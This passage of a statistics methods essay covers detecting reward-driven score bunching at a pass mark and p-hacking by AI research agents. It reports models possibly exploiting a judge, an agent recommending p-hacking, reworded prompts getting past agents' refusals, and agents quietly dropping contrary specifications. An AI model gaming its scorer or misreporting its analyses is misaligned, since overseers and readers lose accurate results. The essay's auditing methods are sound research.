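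The cutoff can also reach the judge through the reports. If the training prompts mention the cutoff, a model may learn to write that its report "meets the 73-point standard". Searching the reports for the number will find most such cases.

### Stating a different cutoff in the prompt

Because retraining is expensive, an analyst could instead ask the trained model to write a report that will score at least 73, then check whether the spike moves from 80 to 73. However, this tests only how the model responds to an instruction. If the spike moves, the model can aim at a number it has just read, but it may have been able to do that before it was trained with the thresholded reward. If the spike stays, it could be a heap, or it could be a habit the model learned when the reward cutoff was 80 and that one sentence in the prompt did not change.

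Research on how models respond to stated thresholds shows that a model can ignore a number even when its reward depended on it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) studied models that may decline to answer a question. The prompt states a target p, the share of the model's answers that should be correct. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs p/(1 − p). If the model has a probability q of being right, the average reward for answering is

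q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

This is positive only when q is above p, so a model that maximizes its reward should decline more often as the target rises. But when He and colleagues reproduced an earlier training method that used this reward, the model declined almost equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

They trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the outputs in a group are wrong and half decline to answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. After normalization, wrong answers get −1 and declined questions get +1 in both cases, so the difference between the targets disappears. Their own method leaves out the division and scales down the rewards at high targets over the course of training to keep it stable. With this method, as the target went from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions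 that a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68 to 81 percent.

The same flaw would not spoil a run with a 0-or-1 reward and a moved score cutoff, because moving the cutoff changes which outputs earn the reward, and the division preserves that difference.

Even a reward centered on the stated number may not make a model precise. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to think for the number of tokens given in the prompt. In one run the targets were 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. The reward fell by 0.0003 for each token above or below the target, so missing by 1,000 tokens lowered it by 0.3, while solving the problem added 1. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.001. If the standard formula held exactly, the density ratio would halve with every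 2.3 tokens of distance from the target, producing an extremely narrow spike. But the length penalties decreased slowly during training, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the runs were too short for the model to keep precisely to its targets.

The prompt test is more useful if the analyst also gives the changed instructions to the reference checkpoint. If both models' scores follow the stated pass mark equally well, the model could already aim at it before the thresholded reward. If only the trained model's scores follow it, the training between the two checkpoints taught the model to aim at pass marks in general. Neither result measures how much of the original spike at 80 came from rewarding 80.

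## Reading the two comparisons together

An analyst can't tell from a comparison with the reference model at the cutoff whether other scores changed in the same way, or from a comparison with placebo cutoffs in the trained model whether the cutoff already stood out before training. An invented example with 10,000 outputs per model shows the benefit of combining the two comparisons.

The pass mark is 80 and each window covers three scores, so R at 80 is the number of outputs scoring 80 to 82 divided by the number scoring 77 to 79. The placebo cutoffs are 70 and 90. Cases A and B are two possible results of training the same reference model.

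| Model | R at 70 | R at 80 | R at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 800/320 = 2.5 | 900/300 = 3.0 | 400/160 = 2.5 |
| Trained, case A | 640/256 = 2.5 | 1,440/240 = 6.0 | 640/256 = 2.5 |
| Trained, case B | 1,000/200 = 5.0 | 1,440/240 = 6.0 | 500/100 = 5.0 |

R at 80 doubles in both cases. The change in its logarithm is

log 6.0 − log 3.0 = 0.69

with a standard error of about 0.10 if the outputs were independent. Chance variation between outputs could hardly produce such a change. But the four counts behind it are the same in A and B, so an analyst who looked only at 80 would reach the same conclusion about both.

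### The double difference

The double difference subtracts the average change at the placebo cutoffs from the change at the real one:

[log trained R(c) − log reference R(c)] − average over placebos k of [log trained R(k) − log reference R(k)]

In case A, R at 70 and 90 did not change, so the double difference is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. In case B, R doubled at 70 and 90 as well, so the double difference is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

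In case A, training multiplied every count below 80 by 0.8 and every count from 80 upward by 1.6, the step that a thresholded reward should produce. In case B, the heaps at all three multiples of 10 grew relative to the counts at the scores just below them, as they would under sharpening.

The placebo counts add some uncertainty. In case A the standard error of the double difference is about 0.12, so the 95 percent interval for the extra growth at 80 runs from a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. If clustering by prompt raises the variance by a factor of 2.9, as in the earlier example, the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.0. Neither interval allows for the possibility that 80 would have changed differently from 70 and 90 anyway, and two placebos provide little evidence about that.

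Sharpening alone can also produce a small double difference, because it multiplies log R instead of adding to it. By the earlier formula, which is only approximate for three-point windows, sharpening that raises R from 2.5 to 5.0 at a placebo would raise it from 3.0 to 6.9 at 80. The double difference would then be 0.14, or 15 percent extra growth at 80, even if the reward contributed nothing. The analyst can limit this error by choosing placebos whose R in the reference model is close to that of the real cutoff.

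Placebo cutoffs must also have no incentives attached to them. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a methods review, states the corresponding assumption for policy research, that no other policy changes the outcome at the placebo values. Suppose the developer in case A had also paid a bonus for scores of 90 or more, and the bonus doubled R at 90. The average placebo change would rise from 0 to 0.35, and the double difference would fall by half, to 0.35.

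Finally, all the models need the same prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested language models for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, shows what can go wrong. The effect of race on hiring ratings seemed to depend on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers compared the wordings on shared applications, the two estimates were −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, both with intervals that included zero. The apparent effect came from differences in which applications each group had received.

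### Effects created by the ends of a scale

The double difference uses logarithms because subtracting raw counts can suggest an effect where there is none. Suppose the analyst of case B measures each spike as the count in the upper window minus the count in the lower one. This excess rises by 600 outputs at 80, by 320 at 70 and by 160 at 90. Subtracting the average placebo rise of 240 leaves 360 outputs that seem due to the pass mark, although R doubled at every cutoff.

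*Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews this problem for outcomes such as counts and yes/no results, for which ordinary differences in differences have caused trouble. The double difference in log R is the logarithm of a ratio of ratios. For counts, Lee and Lee recommend a form of Poisson regression, which models changes as multiplicative.

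Pass rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, which makes subtraction even more misleading. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of passing by 9 on both hard and easy prompts, but the pass rate rose by 40 percentage points on the hard ones and by only 9 on the easy ones, which had little room to improve. A difference in differences would give the hard prompts an extra benefit of 31 points from training.

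Average ratings can mislead in the same way at the bottom of a scale. Suppose training makes two groups of reports worse by one point each. The first group's average falls from 3 to 2. The second group's average would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, but the judge gives no score below 1, so it falls only to 1. The difference in differences is half a point, entirely because of the scale's lower limit.

*CoMPASS* (2026), which measures how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided attachments to them, had a floor of this kind. It is a pre-registered audit, meaning the researchers fixed their analyses in advance, and each planned test subtracts a control score from a treatment score. The researchers repeated all the tests with a second judge, which rarely gave a 0. The average control score was 0.289 with the first judge and 1.207 with the second.

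The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the second judge's floor weakened or reversed effects where the control scores had been lowest. Under that judge, both Claude models in the study had negative effects on all three dimensions. The researchers therefore treat the ranking as their main finding and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge. These tests used single differences, so they do not directly demonstrate the problem in a double difference, but a double difference of ratings would have the same problem because it is built from the same kind of subtraction.

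### Moving the cutoff to 77

The developer of case A now returns to the reference checkpoint and trains again with the pass mark at 77.

| Model | R at 77 | R at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 300/850 = 0.35 | 900/300 = 3.0 |
| Trained with a pass mark of 80 | not needed here | 1,440/240 = 6.0 |
| Trained with a pass mark of 77 | 469/664 = 0.71 | 1,407/469 = 3.0 |

R at 77 doubles, and R at 80 returns to its value in the reference model. R at 77 still stays below 1 because the lower window, from 74 to 76, contains 75, a multiple of 5 that the judge favors, while the upper window contains no multiple of 5. With no tall bar at 77, the doubling would be easy to miss, and the analyst has to compare the retrained model with the reference to see it.

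Sharpening should have had the opposite effect at 77, lowering the ratio, because it enlarges the judge's heap at 75, which is in the lower window. If sharpening had caused the original spike, as in case B, R at 80 would have stayed near 6 after retraining.

However, both ratios count the outputs scoring 77 to 79, which are in the numerator at 77 and the denominator at 80. If the new reward had only added outputs at those three scores, raising their number from 300 to 600, R at 80 would have dropped to 900/600, or 1.5. An analyst might mistake that for the loss of a heap, even though the number of outputs scoring 80 to 82 was the same as in the reference model. A pass mark of 73 would avoid the overlap.

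### Patterns and their rival explanations

The table lists the main combinations of results. "Growth" means the change from the reference model to the trained one.

| Spike in the reference model | Growth at c compared with placebos | After the cutoff moves | Cause supported | Rival cause left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Larger at c | Spike follows | The reward | A filter at the cutoff, or a judge that knows the pass mark |
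| Smaller than in the trained model | Larger at c | The growth follows and the old heap stays | The reward, acting on an existing heap (case A) | A filter, or a judge that knows the pass mark |
| Smaller than in the trained model | About equal | Enlarged spike stays | Sharpening (case B) | A reward effect too small to detect |
| As large as in the trained model | No growth at either | Spike stays | A heap from the judge or score formula | Earlier training with the same cutoff |
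| None or smaller | Larger at c | Spike stays | Another change in the final stage, such as a report format that scores c | A stock report that the reward favored and that still passes |
| None or smaller | Larger at c | Spike disappears and none forms at the new cutoff | The reward together with something peculiar to c | The reward alone, if the model rarely reaches the new cutoff |
| None | No growth at either | No spike at either cutoff | No effect on the shape of the distribution | A step that noisy scoring has blurred |

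An auditor who has only the finished model can't measure the growth, but can check whether R is higher at c than at the placebos. A higher R at c is consistent with every row that has a spike, including the fourth, because a rubric can make scores heap at the pass mark and nowhere else.

It helps to decide how to describe each result before seeing the scores. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) did this for a study of models that check whether clauses in a document are still in force. One test was whether a reviewing model would trust a false registry entry over the text it was given. If the result was not significant, the researchers would write "We found no evidence of deference" rather than claim that the reviewer does not defer. They also decided that if there were too few distinct clauses, they would describe the results without generalizing to other clauses.

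### When a cause is ruled out

An analyst can rule out a benign cause only by naming it and finding a result it cannot explain. In case A, an existing heap cannot explain why R doubled at 80, provided the scorer and sampling settings did not change. Sharpening is a poor explanation because R did not grow at 70 or 90, and it is even poorer once R has risen at 77. To exclude a filter, the analyst needs the complete generation log.

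No single result excludes every benign cause. The strongest evidence comes from several training runs randomly assigned to different cutoffs, with every output saved and a scorer that has no access to the pass mark. If the spike follows the cutoff in those runs by more than the usual variation between runs, the analyst can reasonably conclude that benign causes don't fully explain it. They may still explain part of it, as in case A, where the judge's heap gives an R of 3 before the reward has any effect.

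If the scorer changed between the two measurements, a benign cause remains possible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a new version of a judge may assess an item differently or may give the same assessment a different number. Scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. The newer Qwen judge in the study listed 0.77 more defects per item than the older one, yet its overall verdicts were more positive. This finding is tentative because a single language model classified the judges' explanations. The paper estimates that rescoring about 24 well-chosen items is usually enough to check a sound judge, but it recommends checking the full pool when the result is close to a decision threshold. A spike at one score is sensitive enough to justify the full check.

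Ruling out optimization (the reward causing or enlarging the spike) is harder. Suppose case A had only 1,000 outputs per model, with every count a tenth as large. The double difference would still be 0.69, but its standard error would be 0.39 and the two-sided p-value about 0.08. The 95 percent interval would run from a factor of 0.93 to 4.3. These data would be compatible with both no effect and a fourfold one, so the non-significant result would rule out neither optimization nor the benign account.

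*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports a similar result from repeating its analysis on a smaller, audited set of cases. Two differences for the model Gemma had been significant in the original analysis. On the smaller set they were still large, at −47 and −45 percentage points, but they were no longer significant, as both p-values were 0.083 after correction for multiple tests.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a double difference that is inconclusive for another reason. It compared ratings of the same scientific papers from human reviews and from reviews written with a language model's help. Ratings in the assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for papers also written with such help and 0.244 points higher for other papers. The difference of 0.096 points might reflect a preference for machine-assisted writing, but the one-tailed p-value is 0.058, and the study rightly calls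 the evidence weak. The result doesn't prove that there is no such preference, either.

### Equivalence tests

An analyst needs an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis of no effect and may fail to reject it just because the sample is small. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that researchers should instead start from the hypothesis that the data are inconsistent with a valid design, then provide evidence against it.

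Hartman (2021), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, applies the idea to comparisons around a cutoff. Researchers usually defend such comparisons by testing for jumps at the cutoff in people's pre-treatment characteristics and in the density (as in McCrary's test). Fitzgerald, in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects that researchers often treat a non-significant density test as evidence of negligible manipulation. He ran 45 equivalence tests with data from 36 publications to show why this matters.

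The analyst first chooses a margin δ, the largest effect that would count as negligible, and then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is above −δ and one of whether it is below δ. The analyst can conclude that the effect is negligible only if both tests succeed. At the 5 percent level, this means the whole 90 percent confidence interval must lie between −δ and δ. To exclude only an upward effect of the reward, the analyst needs just the second test.

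For case B, suppose the analyst had set the margin at a factor of 1.25 in either direction, so δ is log 1.25, or 0.22. The double difference is 0, with a standard error of 0.13 if the outputs are independent. As a ratio, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.81 to 1.24, just inside the limits of 0.80 and 1.25, so the test succeeds. If clustering multiplies the variance by 2.9, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.44 and the test fails, even though the estimate is still 0.

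More prompts would help, but the analyst would need about 8.5 times as many (around 4,300 instead of 500, at 20 outputs each) for an 80 percent chance of success when the true double difference is zero.

The analyst must fix the margin before seeing the result. Otherwise, an analyst who sees the interval from 0.69 to 1.44 may be tempted to call a factor of 1.5 negligible. The analyst must also justify the margin by how many outputs it allows the reward to account for. If the lower window stays the same, a factor of 1.25 allows 288 of the 1,440 outputs scoring 80 to 82, or almost 3 percent of everything the model wrote. Some developers might find that unacceptable.

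*The Audit Decides the Verdict* is a good model here because it declared margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions beforehand and reported the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

*Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) applies an equivalence test to a quantity much like the change in log R. Its method compares a jump at a policy threshold across years, assuming that the jump would otherwise have stayed constant. The paper tested this assumption by checking whether the jump in each of two public finance measures, the deficit and the fiscal gap, was equivalent in 1999 and 2000. The test did not establish equivalence for either measure at the 10 percent level. Allowing the jump to change steadily over time made the estimated policy effects stronger. An analyst with several checkpoints from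 before the thresholded reward was introduced could test the stability of R in the same way.

A successful equivalence test rules out a sizable effect only from the training that separates the two models. An earlier training stage with the same pass mark could still have had such an effect.

### Large spikes that carry little information

A spike with hundreds of outputs can still be nearly useless for measuring the reward's effect. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proves a version of this for tax kinks. In Huang's model, a known share γ of people appear at the threshold whatever the tax schedule is, and the others respond to a kink of size d. With n people, the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

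min{1, √((γ + d)/(nd²)) + dˢ}

The square-root term is sampling error, which falls as n grows and rises with the background share γ. The term dˢ, in which s describes how smooth the hidden income distribution must be, does not depend on n. It arises because different elasticities can produce exactly the same data, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues identified. A larger kink moves more people, which reduces sampling error, but it also lengthens the stretch of the distribution that nobody can observe.

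Huang's simulations with 5,000 people show the effect of the background share. The elasticity could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 2, a range of 1.9. With no background share, only about six people on average were at the threshold, and the confidence set had an average length of 1.55. With a background share of 10 percent and a kink five times as large, about 527 people were at the threshold, but only 27 of them had responded to the tax, and the average length was 1.74. The elasticity was therefore more uncertain in the second design, even though far more people were at the threshold, but in both designs the confidence set covered most of the possible range.

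The same thing can happen with scores. Suppose the reward adds 50 outputs at exactly 80. If the reference model has 900 outputs there and the trained model has 950, the standard error of the difference is about 43, and the effect can't be distinguished from noise. If the counts are 30 and 80, the standard error is about 10, and the effect is clear. This is another reason to choose a pass mark that the judge uses fairly often but does not favor.

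Small counts cause a different failure. In Huang, when the expected number of people responding was two and there was no background share, conventional 95 percent intervals contained the true elasticity only 85 to 87 percent of the time. With an expected count of 0.2, they did so only 17 to 19 percent of the time. Often nobody was at the threshold, and the usual formula then gave an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero. Exact binomial intervals avoid this, but they are wide. They are also a better choice for R at a placebo cutoff with few outputs.

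Huang's method can estimate the background share from a control sample, which the reference model provides here. The control sample must have the same background share as the treated sample. A precise estimate or a good fit elsewhere in the distribution does not prove that it does. Case B violates this condition because the judge's heap grew during training. The theorems also exclude general rounding, so they apply to a judge's scores only by analogy.

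Without any reference distribution, assumptions about shape have to do all the work. Kubota and Sugasawa (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation*, studied rewards for credit card customers who spend more than a set amount. They treat the spending distribution near the threshold as a mixture,

πf(y) + (1 − π)g(y)

where π is the share of customers who respond, f is their distribution and g is everyone else's. They fit a flexible curve for g to spending away from the threshold, then use a skewed bell curve for f. In one set of simulations, the average error was 0.78, compared with 3.31 for a standard regression discontinuity method. But the simulated spending also came from a mixture of two such groups. With a judging model's scores, the heap at 80 would end up in f, and the analyst would count it as a response to the reward.

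### Real improvement or exploitation

Suppose every test points to the reward in case A. The model may have learned to write reports that deserve at least 80, as the developer wanted, or it may have learned to exploit the scorer, perhaps with confident phrasing that the judge overrates. Either would raise R at 80, and in either case the spike would move with the cutoff to 77. To tell them apart, the developer needs a measure of quality that does not depend on the scorer.

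In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same confusion in research on judges that favor their own answers. Earlier studies subtracted the scores a judge gave to other models' answers from those it gave to its own. This difference mixes favoritism with real differences in quality, so Chen and colleagues introduced separate "gold judgments" as a proxy for each answer's true quality.

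A second language model can serve as the independent measure only if its scores track quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checked this using answers already known to be correct or incorrect. On a five-point scale, judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. When the researchers gave the judges the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, more than doubling the gap. Reports have no single correct answer, but a developer could plant factual errors in some of them and check that the second judge gives those reports lower scores.

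The size of an improvement is harder to measure than its direction. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater compared raw and refined versions of 20 pieces of code. Each preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the human's. Almost all of their disagreement was about the raw versions. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to establish who was right. If the judge was too harsh on the raw code, it exaggerated the improvement, and a developer who checked only the rankings would not notice.

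For small gains, even the direction is uncertain. In the earlier example from Schultzberg, a judge's bias turned a real gain into a measured loss. This happens whenever the judge's extra bias against the new system is larger than the gain that would remain after the judge's ordinary errors.

The most direct check is for human experts to rate reports from both models without knowing the scores or which model wrote them. If scoring is noisy, some difference in quality between the two models' reports is normal even when their scores match. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's noise has one of 5. A report that scores 80 then has an expected true quality of 78 if its model averages 70, and 79 if its model averages 75, because noise raises the weaker model's 80s more on average. So a trained model whose 80s are slightly better than the reference model's has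 not necessarily surpassed what the judge measured.

Suppose that in case A the experts rate 630 (70 percent) of the reference model's 900 reports scoring 80 to 82 as acceptable. The trained model has 1,440 reports in that range, 540 more than the reference model. If the extra reports are as good as the others, about 70 percent of the 1,440 should be acceptable, and the reward has produced real improvement up to the pass mark. If the judge was wrong about all 540, the share should fall to about 44 percent. A share of 57 percent would suggest that the extra reports are about half as likely to be acceptable as the others.

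## The significance threshold in studies written by AI agents

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and journals tend to prefer significant results. AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running code and other software) now write whole studies, so their results could pile up at this threshold. Such a spike would be harder to explain than one at a pass mark of 80, because outsiders cannot retrain the agent and usually don't know whether its training rewarded significance.

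A typical study estimates an effect, such as the change in employment after a minimum wage rises, together with a standard error. The test statistic is

t = estimated effect / standard error

If there is no true effect and the sample is large, 5 percent of the time the absolute value of t will exceed 1.96, so that value corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant. Suppose a researcher's first analysis gives a t of 1.80, and each small change, such as dropping a year of data, moves t by at most 0.1. If the researcher stops at the first value of 1.96 or more, the reported t is between 1.96 and 2.06. When many researchers do this, the distribution of reported t values has a spike just above 1.96.

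Agents sometimes help people p-hack. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavorable days.

### Bunching in human research

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined hypothesis tests from economics articles and found evidence of p-hacking and publication bias. If journals reject insignificant results, the distribution of published test statistics will rise at 1.96 even without p-hacking.

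To separate p-hacking from publication bias, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, examined initial submissions to a journal. These already had significant bunching, so peer review could not fully explain the pattern in published work. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review had more bunching than those they sent to reviewers, but reviewers favored significant results, and overall peer review had little effect on the distribution. The submissions provide a reference from before the journal's selection, although authors may already have chosen not to submit insignificant results.

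P-hacking does not always leave a spike. A simulation on the research-methods blog Data Colada compared slow p-hacking, in which successive p-values are highly correlated, with fast p-hacking, in which they are unrelated. Both raised the false-positive rate from 5 to about 30 percent, but only the slow kind caused bunching.

If there is no true effect, a researcher who can try seven independent analyses has a 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 percent, chance of a significant result. The first significant p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so it does not cluster near 0.05. If the researcher publishes the failures too, the distribution of p-values is flat on both sides of a step at 0.05, like the density ratio for a thresholded reward on a single prompt.

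Fast p-hacking may be more of a concern with agents than with people, because an agent can rebuild an analysis from scratch in minutes, while a person is more likely to adjust an existing one. A lack of bunching in agents' papers is therefore weak evidence that they don't p-hack.

### The spike at exactly 2

Articles often report a coefficient (the estimated effect) and its standard error but not t, so anyone who wants the distribution of t has to divide one rounded number by another. The invented results below all give the same t when an author rounds the coefficient and standard error to two decimal places.

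| Unrounded coefficient | Unrounded standard error | True t | Reported values | t from reported values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.021 | 1.71 | 0.04 and 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.041 | 0.020 | 2.05 | 0.04 and 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.044 | 0.016 | 2.75 | 0.04 and 0.02 | 2 |

If the reported effect and standard error each have only one significant digit, the only possible t between 1.8 and 2.25 is 2. Rounding therefore moves results from both sides of 1.96 to 2, just above the significance threshold, which looks like p-hacking. The problem is worst for outcomes measured on a small scale. An effect of 0.043 with a standard error of 0.0217 gives a t of 2 after both are rounded to two decimals. The same effect in percentage points, 4.30 with a standard error of 2.17, gives the correct 1.98.

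In a comment on *Methods Matter*, Kranz and Pütz (2022) introduced a method of adjusting for rounding. With the adjustment, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change over time in a group affected by a policy with that in an unaffected group. Evidence remained for studies using instrumental variables, another way of estimating causal effects.

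The best correction is to recalculate t from unrounded results. If these are unavailable, an analyst can drop every estimate whose standard error has too few digits. Let s be the standard error without its decimal point and leading zeros, so that 0.02 becomes 2 and 0.037 becomes 37. If the reported coefficient is exactly twice the standard error, with the same number of decimals, the true t could be as low as

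(2s − 0.5) / (s + 0.5)

This equals 1.96 when s is 37. If s is 37 or more, a reported t of 2 always represents a result of at least 1.96, but it may not if s is lower.

Derounding keeps all the estimates by filling in the missing digits at random many times. For a reported coefficient of 0.04 and standard error of 0.02, about 54 percent of the draws give a t of at least 1.96 if every possible unrounded value is equally likely. The analyst would then count this estimate as 0.54 of a significant result. But if p-hacking is common, the values are not equally likely, because unrounded t-values just above 1.96 are more likely than others.

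Placebo values can also reveal when rounding causes the spike at a t of 2, provided they are equally round numbers. Rounding should create spikes at 1 and 3 as well, and nobody has a reason to p-hack toward a t of 1.

### The 651 papers of the APE project

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project uses agents to write economics papers that estimate the effects of policies. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proposes ideas, fetches public data, writes and runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it in response to feedback. Other models review the papers, which compete against published research in a tournament.

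In March 2026 the economist Scott Cunningham examined 651 of these papers. He wrote in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* that his main question was what agents consider the accepted way to present such findings. He used Claude Code to extract the papers and sent them to OpenAI's models for analysis. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter, GPT-4o classified each paper's research design, estimation method, tables and figures. Most papers used difference-in-differences.

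Cunningham also found a spike at a t of 2 and concluded that the agents p-hacked. He withdrew that claim three days later, after a reader's question made him realize he had divided rounded coefficients by rounded standard errors. When he dropped the t-values of exactly 2, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02. If this is a local ratio R at 1.96, exact 2s made up about a third of the upper window.

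The correction removes the evidence for p-hacking, but it doesn't show that the agents didn't p-hack. A p-hacked result with a true t of 1.98 can easily become 2 after rounding, so dropping results with a t of 2 discards some that p-hacking would produce. Dropping estimates with imprecise standard errors would be safer, because that rule doesn't depend on the value of t.

SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab* lists R code and data among the files that accompany each paper, so an analyst should be able to avoid rounding altogether by rerunning the code and saving the unrounded statistics. Placebo values for unrounded statistics need not be round numbers, but they should not be close to 1.645 or 2.576, the thresholds for significance at the 10 and 1 percent levels, because researchers also have reasons to reach those. If each window extends 0.1 on either side of its value, only two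 placebos fit between 1.96 and 2.576 without overlapping each other or the windows around those thresholds, and none fits between 1.645 and 1.96.

The ratios of 1.52 and 1.02 lack a reference, because we don't know what the ratio would have been if the same agent had analyzed the same data without regard to significance. Published papers by people would be a poor substitute, since their authors choose different questions and may round differently. Even a real spike could come from the review stage instead of the agent's training, if the reviewing models criticize insignificant results and the agent revises its analysis in response.

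### Neutral prompts as a reference

Experiments that vary the instructions have a better reference. Asher and colleagues (2026) had two models analyze data from four papers under eight prompts, running each combination ten times for a total of 640 sessions. The neutral prompts serve as the reference because they show what the models do without pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* summarizes the study as finding that coding agents refused to p-hack, but that rewording the request could get past their refusals.

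Because the model and data stay the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the wording. P-hacking that also happens under neutral prompts cancels out, so the comparison cannot detect it. The experiment is also too small for a bunching test. Each prompt has 80 sessions, so if each window beside 1.96 held 5 percent of the final statistics, it would contain four. The difference in log R between two prompts would then have a standard error of 1.0, so even a tripling of R, which raises log R by 1.1, could easily be chance. The data come from only four papers, which makes the true uncertainty even greater.

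*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 4,946 runs by four models. The models analyzed three datasets, on red cards in soccer, AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views. Every run had to estimate a quantity fixed in advance, report a p-value and state whether the hypothesis was supported. Of the five prompts, one was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two asked the agent to look for support. The stronger of these two openly encouraged p-hacking-style exploration.

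Replacing the "implausible" prompt with the strongest request for support raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the television data and by 66 on the programming data. These gaps compare the two most extreme prompts, so the change from the neutral prompt is smaller. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible had a modest effect.

A support rate rises by the same amount whether the extra supporting runs have a t of 2 or 4, so it does not measure bunching. To test for bunching, one could compare R at 1.96 under the neutral and confirmation-seeking prompts, separately for each dataset. Pooling the datasets would be risky because all runs on one dataset use the same data. If ordinary analyses of the soccer data give a t of about 2, the results will cluster there under every prompt. The neutral runs would show this cluster, but a smooth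 curve through the other runs might not.

An auditing model checked every run for errors such as invented results. It excluded 23 percent of the neutral runs but 57 percent of those under the strongest prompt, which complicates this comparison. The exclusions may have removed much of the crudest p-hacking, so an analyst should calculate R both with and without the excluded runs, as Bertran and colleagues did for support rates.

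Cunningham's follow-up experiment also had a reference condition. He gave 300 Claude agents the same minimum-wage data and a prompt that suggested a negative effect on employment, suggested no effect, or served as a placebo. Personal Learnings reports that agents with the negative prompt changed the estimation method, used longer periods and replaced a yes/no measure of the policy with a continuous one. Their estimates became more negative and their conclusions more confident. These agents were searching for a sign rather than a significance level. A bunching test could miss such a search entirely, because an estimate that moves from a t of 3 to a t of 5 does not add to the count near 1.96.

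### Earlier checkpoints and other significance levels

None of these experiments separates the effects of the model's training from those of its instructions. A developer could do so by giving the same data and neutral prompt to an earlier checkpoint. The base model probably can't complete a long analysis, so the earliest usable reference is a checkpoint that has learned to follow instructions and run code. If that checkpoint's results already bunch at 1.96 as much as the finished agent's, the bunching may come from the published studies in the model's training data. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) uses APE papers to study a related question, whether agents perform better when they follow well-established research paradigms.

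Outsiders can have the agent analyze the same data under prompts that set the significance level at 0.05, 0.01 or 0.10. If the agent searches for significance, the spike should move from 1.96 at the 0.05 level to 2.576 at 0.01 or 1.645 at 0.10. A spike that comes from rounding should stay at 2. Like stating a pass mark in a prompt, this tests whether the agent can aim at a number it has been given, not how it learned to do so.

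The 0.01 level has a further advantage when only rounded results are available. The simplest ratio near 2.576 is 2.5, which falls below the threshold. Rounding raises R at 1.96 but should lower it at 2.576, so a spike just above 2.576 would be hard to attribute to rounding. But 0.01 and 0.10 are also conventions, and agents may have learned to aim for them from the same literature. An unusual level such as 0.03, which corresponds to a t of 2.17, would serve the same purpose as a pass mark of 73.

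### Logs of abandoned analyses

An agent's logs are often a more direct way to look for p-hacking than the distribution of results. Cunningham notes in *Claude Code 50* (2026) that Claude Code saves a file recording its work on a project, including analyses it abandoned. According to Personal Learnings' summary of the logs from his minimum-wage experiment, agents dropped specifications that contradicted the sign suggested in their prompts. A reader of the finished paper would not see this. The logs can also reveal fast p-hacking, because they contain the failed attempts even when the final t is far from 1.96.

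*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used this approach on two machine-learning projects. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data. The agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims in favor of negative results. Seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two projects are too few to show how agents usually behave, but the finding does not depend on assumptions about the shape of a distribution.

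The APE papers allow a similar check on a larger scale. According to SourcePulse, the agents commit a research plan before the analysis, with timestamps to verify the order. An analyst could compare each plan with the specification in the finished paper, then see whether departures from the plan are more common when the unrounded t is between 1.96 and 2.06 than between 2.16 and 2.26.
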